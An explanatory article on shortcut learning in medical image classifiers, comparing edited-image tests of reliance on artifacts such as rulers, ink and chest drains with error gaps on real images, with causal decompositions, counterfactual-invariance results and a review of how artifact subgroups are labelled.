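# Do Edited-Image Tests of Artifact Reliance Predict Errors on Real Images with the Artifact?

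## The two tests and the question between them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of a patient's body and returns a number for how likely a diagnosis is. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match those diagnoses. They don't specify which parts of the picture the network should use. If skin cancers in the training images often lie next to a ruler, responding to the ruler lowers the training error, and the finished classifier may rely on the ruler as well as the skin.

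Researchers check whether a classifier relies on an artifact, such as a ruler, in two ways. They can edit images, pasting a ruler into a photograph or painting one out, and see whether the classifier's output changes. Or they can count its mistakes on real photographs that contain a ruler. Editing needs little more than a stock of images and some software. Counting mistakes is closer to what happens in a clinic, but someone has to find and label real images with rulers. It would be convenient if the editing test predicted those mistakes.

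### From an image to a decision

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a fairly typical classifier for skin cancer. It takes a dermoscopic image, a close-up of the skin taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermoscope, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A stack of layers picks out visual patterns in the pixels, and the last layer returns the probabilities of "malignant" and "benign", which add up to 1. The probability of "malignant" is the image's score.

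Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.49 means "benign", and scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both mean "malignant". So an artifact that changes a score a lot may not change the decision, while a small change near the threshold can.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and the habits behind them

An artifact is a visible feature of an image that is not part of the disease. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) lists seven in skin images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches stuck to the skin. In chest radiographs, the usual examples are drains and pacemakers. A shortcut is an artifact that a classifier has learned to use because it correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. The same artifact can therefore be a shortcut for one classifier and not for another.

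Artifacts correlate with diagnoses because of what clinicians do. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most X-rays in the pneumothorax class of its data contain a drain, and that these patients are already being treated. A classifier that relies on drains would be good at identifying patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

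Rulers in skin images can be linked to malignancy through dermatologists' suspicions. Dermatologists use rulers to measure lesions (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022, *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*), and a diameter of 6 mm is a common yardstick for malignant potential. In a study of size estimation reported by Dermatology Times, participants said after seeing the correct sizes that they were more likely to measure suspicious lesions with a ruler. If dermatologists use rulers more often on suspicious lesions, and cancers are more common among those lesions, then rulers will appear more often beside cancers. The correlation can still be weak. When Bissoto and colleagues split their skin images at random, the correlation between ruler and malignancy was 0.142 in the training set and 0.162 in the test set, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one.

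Some links between an artifact and the diagnosis have less to do with the patient. Dark corners come from the dermoscope, so any link with the diagnosis presumably depends on which clinicians use which instruments on which patients. The link can also be strong. In the images that Nauta and colleagues took from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, coloured calibration patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

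The same habits also make images with an artifact differ from images without it in disease severity, patient characteristics and the hospital that took them. These differences, called the case mix, are the main reason an error count on real images is hard to interpret.

### The table of diagnosis and artifact

Each image falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the lesion is malignant and whether a ruler is present. The counts below come from *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), which tabulates the training part of a dermoscopy dataset. Its makers skewed the dataset on purpose, so the rates are not those of any clinic. The counts for images without a ruler are approximate because they were calculated from the published totals and percentages.

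| | Ruler in the image | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 295 (aligned) | about 70 |
| Benign | 446 (conflicting) | about 1,010 |

In this training data, a ruler appears with 81% of the malignant lesions and 31% of the benign ones, so it points to "malignant". Most ruler images are still benign, but about 40% are malignant, compared with about 6% of the images without a ruler. A classifier that has learned this association will tend to give ruler images higher malignancy scores. That helps on the 295 aligned images, whose artifact points to the right diagnosis, and hurts on the 446 conflicting images, whose artifact points to the wrong one.

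The absence of an artifact can also mislead. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a study of chest drains, builds this into its training data, where 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain "and vice versa", so a pneumothorax without a drain also goes against the pattern. This group is the dangerous one in practice because it contains the untreated patients.

Sometimes a dataset has no real images with a particular combination of diagnosis and artifact. The data used by Nauta and colleagues contain no malignant images with a colour patch. Counting errors on real images from that archive could not have shown how their classifier handles such images, so they had to make them.

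### One ruler image through each test

In an insertion test, a researcher runs a classifier on a photograph of a benign mole with no ruler, pastes a ruler beside the mole, and runs the classifier again. If the score rises from 0.30 to 0.62 (invented scores), the test's output for this image is a change of +0.32 and, at a threshold of 0.5, a flip from benign to malignant. Because the mole is the same in both images, the change must come from the edit.

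Studies insert the artifact in different ways. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, prepared ruler marks in advance and placed them at slightly different sizes, angles and positions. Nauta and colleagues cut real colour patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, then discarded the images where a patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, superimposed scale bars from several manufacturers on the same 130 lesions, making six full copies of the set in addition to the plain one. Each copy is a poisoned test set, in which every image carries the inserted artifact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that a check found no statistically significant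 difference between these superimposed scale bars and rulers physically present on the skin. This is reassuring about those scale bars, but it does not show that there is no difference.

A removal test starts with a real photograph that already contains a ruler and has a score of, say, 0.58. The researcher marks the ruler's pixels, has an inpainting program replace them with plausible skin, and runs the classifier again. If the score falls to 0.35, the change is −0.23. Removal is harder than insertion, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues chose insertion. Nauta and colleagues did both, and found that their masks sometimes missed the rim of a colour patch. They widened the masks because the inpainting program might have copied the rim's colour and restored the patch. They also ran a sham edit, which applies the same operation where there is no artifact. They inpainted random ellipses in patch-free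 images and measured how far the scores moved, because the inpainting itself could change a score.

Both tests measure synthetic sensitivity, the change in a classifier's score or error between an image and its edited version.

The natural-subgroup test uses only real, unedited images. Suppose the classifier gives a benign mole with a ruler beside it a score of 0.55, which is above the threshold for "malignant". This is one error, but there is no ruler-free version of the image to compare it with. The test therefore compares groups of images. The natural subgroup is all the real images in a dataset that carry the artifact, and the natural gap is the error rate on this subgroup minus the error rate on artifact-free real images with the same diagnosis. If the classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 benign moles with rulers and 12 of 100 without, the natural gap is 18 percentage points. For malignant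 lesions, the same shortcut should make the gap negative, because the ruler pushes the classifier toward the correct diagnosis. Pooling the two diagnoses can therefore hide both effects.

Natural subgroups can be large. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a test set of 4,124 real images with dark corners. But even a large subgroup can have a different mix of cases from the images without the artifact. For example, the moles that someone chose to measure may be harder to diagnose, whether or not the ruler is in the image.

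Occasionally, researchers can photograph the same case with and without the artifact. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 lesions before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. Because the ink is real and the lesions are the same, neither bad editing nor case mix can explain a difference in results between the two sets. This method requires taking new photographs, so it can't be used on an existing archive.

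### The usual measures

An image's score is *s* before the edit and *s′* after it. Over *n* images, the mean absolute score change is (1/*n*) Σ |*s′* − *s*|, which ignores the direction of each change. The signed mean change, (1/*n*) Σ (*s′* − *s*), keeps the direction, so rises and falls cancel. The flip rate is the share of images whose decision changes.

These measures can disagree on the same data. Suppose four benign moles score 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.10 in the original images, and 0.45, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 after a ruler is inserted. The mean absolute change is 0.125, but the signed mean change is zero. Two of the four decisions flip in opposite directions, so the number of errors stays at one.

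Mikołajczyk and colleagues report that a pasted ruler changed the scores of benign lesions by 1.23 percentage points on average, but by up to 19.91 in a single image. For black frames, they counted 31 benign lesions classified as malignant before the edit and 228 after it. They report the difference, 197 of 884, as the number of lesions that switched, but this is a net count, which equals the number of switches only if no lesion switched from malignant to benign. Nauta and colleagues report direction separately from size. Along with the mean absolute change, they give the share of images in which the probability of the correct class fell and the average fall among those images.

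The remaining measures describe errors on both edited and real images. Subgroup error is the share of wrong decisions within a group of images. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy or benign cases that it labels as not diseased. In the surgical-marker study, sensitivity on the unmarked lesions was 95.7% (22 of 23 melanomas) and specificity was 84.1% (90 of 107 benign moles). With ink on the skin, sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 45.8%.

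AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy image in which the diseased image has the higher score, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the same study, it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of many benign moles above the threshold, but most melanomas still scored higher than those moles. An artifact that added the same amount to every score would not change AUROC but could still greatly reduce specificity.

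Radiography studies often report AUROC on natural subgroups. For pneumothorax, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on the subset with drains and 0.77 on the subset without. The drain may be helping the classifier, or the cases that doctors drain may be easier to see, and these three numbers fit either explanation.

### Two meanings of "trap set"

Bissoto, Valle and Avila introduced the term "trap set" for skin images. They annotated 3,466 dermoscopic images by hand for the seven artifacts, then built a training set and a test set in which the artifacts correlate with malignancy in opposite directions. A classifier that learns to rely on the artifacts in training is therefore misled by them at test time. All the images are real, but they were divided between the sets to create this reversal. Bissoto and colleagues later made the strength of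 the bias adjustable. At the highest setting, the correlation between ruler and malignancy is 0.352 in training and −0.335 at test, and a network with ordinary training has a test AUROC of only 0.58. The dataset in the table above is a trap set of this kind. In its test set, a ruler appears with 86% of the benign lesions and 8% of the malignant ones.

Some authors use "trap set" loosely to include edited sets, and the 2020 paper's wording allows this, since it presents trap sets as a case of "artificially biased" and "manipulated" data. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added a line or faint noise to everyday photographs and made three test sets: one with the mark on the same class as in training, one with the mark on the opposite class, and one with no mark. These edited sets test insertion, whereas a trap set in the strict sense tests natural subgroups and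 comes with its own skewed training data. A failure on a strict trap set shows what a network learns from that data, but does not show that a classifier already in use has learned the same thing.

### What an edit is supposed to predict

Audits often include both kinds of evidence without comparing them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) covers seven natural artifacts in skin images, including a ruler annotated in 260 images, and two artifacts that the researchers inserted, a microscope and a timestamp. The inserted artifacts are different objects from the natural ones, so the two tests cannot be compared on the same artifact.

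That comparison matters to anyone who has only the result of the edited-image test. Suppose pasting rulers into images changes a fifth of a classifier's benign predictions to malignant. Will the classifier also misclassify real benign moles photographed with a ruler? And if pasted rulers change nothing, is the classifier safe to use on those photographs?

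## What each test estimates, and when the two should agree

Suppose pasting rulers into photographs of benign moles raises a classifier's error rate by 8 percentage points. In unedited photographs of benign moles, the error rate could still be 20 points higher with a ruler than without one, or no higher at all, even if the insertion test worked perfectly, because the two tests measure different quantities. A short derivation shows how they are related.

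### Splitting the natural gap

The definitions here apply to images with the same diagnosis, such as benign. A is 1 if an image had a ruler in it when the clinic took it, and 0 if it did not. For every image, whichever value A has, L(1) is the classifier's error on the image with a ruler, and L(0) is its error on the same image without one. An error is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average error is an error rate. For example, E[L(0) | A=1] is the error rate the classifier would have on the images that really have a ruler if their rulers were not there.

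In this notation, the definition of the natural gap becomes

natural gap = E[L(1) | A=1] − E[L(0) | A=0]

Subtracting E[L(0) | A=1] and adding it back gives

natural gap = E[L(1) − L(0) | A=1] + (E[L(0) | A=1] − E[L(0) | A=0])

The first term is the ruler's effect on the images that have one. The bracketed term is the case mix, which is how much the two groups' error rates would differ if no image had a ruler. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any classifier and any dataset.

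*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same split for treatments and patients, and calls the second part selection bias. This bias can reverse the sign of a comparison. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a textbook chapter, describes a perfect doctor who gives each of ten patients either surgery or chemotherapy, whichever will keep that patient alive longer. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the five patients who get it. But with chemotherapy those five would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other five, so even after surgery they live 0.4 years less. Similarly, images with rulers could have a low error rate even if rulers cause errors, if clinicians mostly measured easy moles.

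According to the chapter, nobody can ordinarily calculate the parts separately, because each patient gets only one treatment. But researchers testing a classifier can run it again on an edited image, which stands in for the missing photograph.

Research on fairness uses a closely related split. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes how to divide the gap in error rates between two groups of people with the same true label into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect that runs through other variables, and a spurious part. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), which credits the formula to Zhang and Bareinboim, explains the spurious part as the difference that would remain if both groups had the same value of the attribute that defines them. If that attribute is "has a ruler", the spurious part is the case mix.

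The indirect effect matters for chest drains because the lung would look different in the radiograph if the doctor had never inserted the drain. Painting out the tube leaves the treated lung unchanged, so L(0) has to mean the error on the same image without the visible drain. The treatment's effect on the lung then counts as case mix.

### What removal and insertion estimate

A removal test estimates the first term of the split. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of real images of benign moles with rulers, and 24% of the same images after an inpainting program removes the rulers. The effect is 6 points. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of benign moles photographed without a ruler, the natural gap is 20 points (30 minus 10), of which 6 are effect and 14 are case mix (24 minus 10).

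An insertion test starts from the other group. Suppose the error rate on the ruler-free images rises from 10% to 18% after a researcher pastes a ruler into each one. These 8 points estimate E[L(1) − L(0) | A=0], the effect on images that lack the artifact, which does not appear in the split above. It appears if one adds and subtracts E[L(1) | A=0] instead:

natural gap = E[L(1) − L(0) | A=0] + (E[L(1) | A=1] − E[L(1) | A=0])

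The case-mix part is now the difference between the two groups when every image has a ruler, which is 12 points (30 minus 18). So the 20-point gap can be split into 6 plus 14 or 8 plus 12, and both splits are correct.

All of this assumes that the edits do nothing except add or remove a ruler. In practice, inpainting can leave a blur that makes a mole harder to classify. If editing error means the extra mistakes that come from the edit itself, then

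removal estimate = effect on carriers − editing error

insertion estimate = effect on non-carriers + editing error

The signs differ because the edited image is the one without a ruler in a removal test and the one with a ruler in an insertion test. Mistakes caused by the editing itself therefore make a removal test understate the ruler's effect and an insertion test overstate it.

A sham edit gives a rough correction. Suppose that inpainting patches of ordinary skin adds 3 points to the error rate. The error rate without rulers would then be 21%, not the 24% measured after removal. The effect on carriers becomes 9 points, and the contribution of case mix becomes 11. If pasting itself also adds 3 points, the effect on non-carriers falls from 8 points to 5, and carriers, rather than non-carriers, now seem more affected.

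The correction accounts only for editing faults that the sham reproduces. Inpainting plain skin doesn't reproduce faults specific to a ruler, such as an edge the mask missed or a pasted ruler's missing shadow.

### Why the effect differs between carriers and non-carriers

Even perfect edits can give different answers in the two groups. The table below keeps the uncorrected numbers and adds an invented explanation for them, in which benign moles are either plain or atypical. Atypical moles make up 25% of the images without a ruler and 75% of those with one, because dermatologists measure the moles that worry them.

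| | Plain moles | Atypical moles | Images that lack a ruler | Images that carry a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without the ruler | 3% | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| Error with the ruler | 12% | 36% | 18% | 30% |
| Effect of the ruler | 9 points | 5 points | 8 points | 6 points |

The ruler causes fewer additional errors on atypical moles, perhaps because the classifier already mistakes many of them for malignant ones without it. Since the carriers are mostly atypical, the ruler's average effect on them is smaller. But if plain moles score far below the threshold and atypical ones just below it, the ruler will change the classification of more atypical moles than plain ones.

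Measurements on real classifiers show differences of this kind. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to add and remove artifacts. The model adds noise to an image, then removes the noise step by step while a second network steers the result towards "drain" or "no drain". The researchers trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which every pneumothorax image had a chest drain. Removing drains lowered its score by 0.04 on average, and adding them raised it by 0.22. For malignancy, removing rulers changed the score by 0.15 and adding them changed it by 0.20. For an enlarged heart, removing pacemakers had a larger effect than adding them, 0.40 against 0.26.

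These are changes in scores, averaged over both diagnoses, so they don't show how much each group's error rate would change. The asymmetry may arise because the two groups of images differ, or because the generator is better at drawing a drain than at erasing one. Still, someone who ran only the removal test might have concluded that the drain classifier hardly used drains.

### From scores to errors

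An artifact that shifts every score in the same direction can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a classifier scores 100 benign and 100 malignant lesions, with a threshold of 0.5 for calling a lesion malignant. Without rulers, it gets 15 benign and 25 malignant lesions wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Suppose also that a pasted ruler raises every score by 0.10, and that 12 of the benign and 12 of the malignant lesions had scores between 0.40 and 0.50. The ruler moves these 24 lesions above the threshold, which adds 12 errors on benign lesions and removes 12 on malignant ones, so accuracy is still 80%.

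| | Without rulers | With pasted rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions called malignant | 15 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Malignant lesions called benign | 25 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

All 200 scores changed and 24 decisions changed, but the number of errors stayed at 40 because the 12 extra false alarms offset the 12 melanomas that the classifier would otherwise have missed.

The cancellation depends on how common the disease is. With 900 benign and 100 malignant lesions and the same error rates, the ruler would add 108 false alarms and still prevent only 12 missed melanomas, so accuracy would fall from 84% to 74.4%. Unchanged accuracy on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show that accuracy would hold up in a clinic where most lesions are benign.

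The AUROC stays the same too, because the order of the scores does not change. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for classifiers that detect fluid around the lung. It varies the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. For each classifier, it gives the share of decisions that change when a generator redraws the image in the other view, and the difference in AUROC between the two views on real images. The classifiers were trained at ten levels of bias, and the paper concludes that the edited pairs expose shortcut learning that accuracy metrics miss.

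That may well be right, but some of the disagreement could come from the choice of measures. A change in decisions and a difference in AUROC can diverge even when the edits are perfect and the case mix is equal.

### Conditions for agreement

If an insertion test, a removal test and a natural gap are all to give the same number, four things have to be true.

The edits must be faithful. A pasted ruler should affect the classifier as a real one would, a removed ruler should leave no trace, and the lesion should stay the same. Keeping the lesion the same is harder when a generator makes the edit. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator trained on data where an artifact and a disease tend to occur together may change signs of the disease along with the artifact. They tried to limit this by training the steering network only on diseased images and confining the changes to a small region.

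Their results also give a rough idea of how much scores still change when the artifact is no longer a useful clue, which was the case when only half of the diseased training images carried it. The average score changes in either direction were then at most 0.04, but the mean absolute change was still 0.12 for pacemakers and 0.09 for rulers. Some of that is probably editing error, though a classifier can also respond to an artifact that was useless in training.

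Faithfulness also requires a single, well-defined artifact. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* lists the same dose for every unit among the assumptions behind any such calculation. Real rulers vary in size, colour and distance from the lesion. If a researcher pastes one small ruler in the corner of every image, the test measures the effect of that ruler.

For the two tests to agree, real images with and without the artifact must have the same case mix, or the comparison must adjust for the difference. In the table of plain and atypical moles, the adjustment requires only real images. Comparing images with and without rulers gives a difference of 9 points for plain moles and 5 for atypical ones. Weighting these differences by the share of each mole type among images with rulers gives an average of 6 points, which matches the removal test. Weighting them by the shares among images without rulers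 gives 8, which matches the insertion test.

The adjustment works in this example because the groups differ in only one way and the data include that difference. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the assumption that the recorded variables capture every relevant difference "fundamentally untestable". Dividing the images into finer groups helps only until some groups contain no images with the artifact, or none without it.

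Adjusting for differences between patient groups can require discarding many images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare generated chest radiographs with real ones from a different scanner, but pneumonia was three times as common in one scanner's test images (437 of 7,156) as in the other's (216 of 10,837). They therefore discarded real images until the proportions of each combination of pneumonia status and age group matched. One matched set had only 2,542 images, 153 of them showing pneumonia. The matching did not cover severity, so patients of the same age with pneumonia could still be sicker in one group.

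For both tests to match the natural gap, the artifact must have the same effect on images that carry it and images that don't. Otherwise removal and insertion estimate different effects, and at most one of them can equal the natural gap, even with perfect edits. If the two groups have the same case mix, this condition should almost always hold, because similar images should respond similarly to an artifact such as a ruler. If the gap has to be adjusted for differences in case mix, the condition may not hold, and the choice of weights then determines which test the adjusted gap should match.

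Finally, both tests must count errors separately for each diagnosis. A mean change of 0.12 in the model's score when images are edited is not equivalent to a 12-point difference in error rate between real images with and without the artifact.

These conditions are sufficient for agreement, but the tests can also agree by luck. If the sham edit in the ruler example had added 14 points of error instead of 3, the corrected removal estimate would be 20 points, equal to the natural gap, and case mix would contribute nothing. Without a sham edit, the tests would appear to disagree seriously on the same data. Errors in the opposite direction can also make two faulty estimates match.

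### What counterfactual invariance guarantees

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the output. Such a classifier would pass an editing test perfectly, because every image would get the same score with and without the ruler. They then prove what this invariance implies for real, unedited data, which depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label.

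When a biopsy determines the label, the disease is a cause of how the lesion looks in the image. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction, because the classifier infers the cause from its effect. Under their model of this case, an invariant classifier's scores are independent of the artifact among images with the same diagnosis, so the natural gap is zero for both benign and malignant lesions.

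Users of editing tests need a result like this, but the model behind it assumes that, within a diagnosis, the parts of the image that the artifact does not affect are independent of the artifact. This rules out differences in case mix between images with and without the artifact. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work, since in practice the artifact and the unaffected parts of the image may share a common cause. In the ruler example, a classifier that ignored rulers could still have a natural gap of 14 points, because benign moles with rulers are harder to classify.

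When somebody assigns the label by looking at the image, the image is a cause of the label. In that case, if the artifact and the label are associated only through a common cause, an invariant classifier's scores are independent of the artifact across all images together, but not necessarily among images with the same diagnosis.

Suppose two clinics each photograph 100 lesions, of which 20 look suspicious. The first clinic always uses a ruler and labels all 20 suspicious lesions malignant. The second never uses a ruler and labels only 10 of them malignant. A classifier that ignores rulers and flags every suspicious lesion will flag 20 at each clinic. Among the lesions labelled benign, it wrongly flags none of the 80 at the first clinic and 10 of the 90 at the second. The natural gap is −11 points, even though rulers don't affect the classifier. The whole gap is case mix, caused by the clinics'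 different standards for labelling a lesion malignant.

How the artifact and label came to be associated can also matter. If the association is "purely spurious" and comes from selection, meaning that the artifact and label both influence which images enter the dataset, independence within each diagnosis holds again even when the image causes the label. An association is purely spurious, roughly, when the parts of the image that the artifact does not affect would be enough to estimate the label if the artifact and label were not associated.

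Veitch and colleagues' other main result concerns populations with the same causal structure and disease prevalence as the training population but a different association between label and artifact. Among all invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest expected loss in the training population also has the lowest expected loss in every such population. Loss here means squared error or cross-entropy, the usual measures of how far predicted probabilities are from the labels. In the anti-causal case, the result needs no further assumptions. When the image causes the label, the association must also be purely spurious. If it comes from a common cause instead of selection, that cause's influence must simply add to the image's influence on the label.

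*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling changes in where data come from, explains why independence within a diagnosis protects a classifier. The classifier's predictions then depend only on its performance on each diagnosis and how common each diagnosis is, not on the share of images with the artifact.

Suppose, for example, that there is no case mix and 20% of lesions are malignant. An invariant classifier errs on 10% of benign and 20% of malignant lesions, so its overall error is 12% however often rulers appear. A second classifier has the same error rates when there is no ruler, but with a ruler it errs on 18% of benign and 8% of malignant lesions. In the training set that Zaigrajew and colleagues tabulated, rulers appear with 31% of benign and 81% of malignant lesions. At those rates, the second classifier's overall error is also 12.0%. In their test set, where the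 rates are 86% and 8%, it rises to 17.3%. An insertion test could distinguish the two classifiers even though overall accuracy on data like the training data could not.

However, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier need not have the best worst-case performance. They use a case like one where a visible sign appears only in patients who have both the disease and the artifact. The sign never produces a false positive, so a classifier should use it in every population, but an invariant classifier must ignore it because the sign disappears when the artifact does.

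Equal error rates also do not imply invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with a binary outcome and a binary cause. For example, suppose a classifier flags 20% of benign moles with a ruler and 20% of those without one, and the two groups have the same case mix. The ruler might never change a decision, or it could flip up to 40% of decisions, half in each direction, and produce the same two rates. If both rates were 50%, the share of flips could be anything from none to all. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no pattern of independence in the observed data bounds how often the output would change.

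So a natural gap of zero doesn't prove that a classifier ignores an artifact. But if a ruler only pushes scores up, as one would expect from a shortcut that points to "malignant", flips cannot cancel within a diagnosis. Equal error rates with equal case mix would then mean there were no flips.

Whether the two tests should agree also depends on the kind of invariance meant. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) measures invariance in already trained classifiers and distinguishes strict invariance, where each output stays the same, from distributional invariance, where individual outputs may change as long as their overall distribution does not. Distributional invariance is enough for predicting an error rate, but strict invariance may matter to a patient whose diagnosis changes because of a ruler in the image.

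Strict invariance is probably unattainable. Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier is exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that the artifact affects. Since a ruler can lie almost anywhere in a photograph, a classifier that met this standard might have to ignore the whole picture. Any useful classifier will therefore probably show some synthetic sensitivity, and the theorems of Veitch and colleagues do not establish how large a natural gap a small sensitivity implies.

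Their experiments offer some evidence on approximate invariance, using text instead of images. They trained language models on product reviews in which sentiment was associated with the label, with and without a penalty for violating the independence that their theory predicts. For the editing test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. For the natural test, they resampled real reviews so that the association weakened or reversed, much like a trap set. Without the penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association changed, in one case to below chance.

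The right penalty improved the results of both tests. When the label caused the text, using the wrong penalty, which discourages dependence over all reviews together instead of within each label, made models more sensitive to the swapped adjectives. Veitch and colleagues report the two tests separately and do not check whether the models whose predictions changed least under editing were also the most accurate on the resampled reviews.

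## How natural artifact subgroups are labelled and what limits them

Public image archives usually record a diagnosis for each image, but not whether the image shows a ruler, ink or a chest drain. To calculate a natural gap, researchers have to choose which artifacts to look for, identify the images that show them, and group the images by artifact and diagnosis. A mistake at any of these steps changes the measured gap even though the classifier stays the same.

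### Choosing the artifacts

Researchers often start with a list of artifacts to label. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) took hair, frames and rulers from earlier literature and put everything else, including ink, gel bubbles, patches and dust, into a category called "other". That choice limits which subgroups anyone can study later, because the labels don't separate images with ink, for instance, from the rest of "other".

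Another way is to start from a classifier's mistakes. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a radiologist reviewed a pneumothorax classifier's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to group images that a classifier represents similarly, then inspected the groups with the best and worst predictions. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they suspected that heart-monitor cables were affecting the predictions, so they labelled 100 images from each group for cables. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst group and 10% of the sample from the best. Among images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. This pattern would be expected if the classifier treated cables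 as a sign of disease.

If researchers pick an artifact because errors cluster around it, the same images will tend to show a higher error rate with the artifact than without it, partly by chance. A new set of real images gives a less biased estimate of this gap.

### Labelling skin images

In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 dataset and published masks, black-and-white images marking the pixels that an artifact covers. They found vignetting (dark corners or a dark circular border) in 9,187 images (about 36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (about 14%) and ink in 621 (about 2%).

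Annotators outlined the ink by hand and fitted a circle around the undarkened part of each vignetted image. For rulers and hair, a neural network called ChimeraNet drew a first mask, and annotators corrected it where necessary. To check the masks, the annotators first met regularly to agree on what distinguishes ink from debris and where a shadow ends. They then corrected vignetting masks that were too tight or too loose, and spot-checked the ink masks. Finally, three reviewers reviewed the ink annotations and two reviewed all the vignetting masks, and senior investigators helped settle disagreements.

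Wegley and colleagues report reviewer numbers for the final audit only for ink and vignetting, so the ruler labels seem to come from ChimeraNet and the annotators' corrections. On another collection of skin images, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but this is easy when most pixels are plain skin. Its Jaccard index, the overlap between the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area, was 0.65. For a natural subgroup, what matters is the share of images with a wrong ruler label, which neither figure measures. The archive also stores hair and ruler masks under one file type, so anyone who wants the ruler images may first have to separate them from images that only have hair.

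Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled 6,000 images: 2,000 real ones and 4,000 made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images resembling a training set. A professional with more than four years' experience of the ISIC collection did the labelling. The team measured agreement between annotators on a small subsample using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of images on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The mean was over 0.70, with the highest values for rulers and the lowest for "other". If each annotator finds an artifact in a quarter of the images, which is about the rate for rulers in the real ones, *p*ₑ is 0.625, and a kappa of 0.70 means that they agree on about 89% of images. They would still disagree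 on one image in nine.

Software can speed up the search for artifacts. *Skin Deep Unlearning* used colour thresholds to find ink in 35,574 images, and people then double-checked the labels. People labelled rulers without software. If the double-check covered only images the thresholds flagged, images with ink of an unexpected colour would have stayed in the "clean" group.

### Labelling chest drains

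Three groups have labelled drains by hand. For *Hidden Stratification*, one radiologist labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set of NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) created NEATX by labelling another 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. Two team members without medical training separately rated each image from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain), and the team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students independently labelled images from CheXpert, another public collection, and discussed any disagreements. They discarded images they could not settle and continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

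Both non-expert sets therefore lack the doubtful images, and Olesen and colleagues warn that the remaining images may not be representative. They also point out that the two NIH label sets differ in how common drains are. The radiologist found drains in 80% of pneumothorax images, whereas the rate in the NEATX labels is 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. The two sets cover different patients, so part of the difference may be real.

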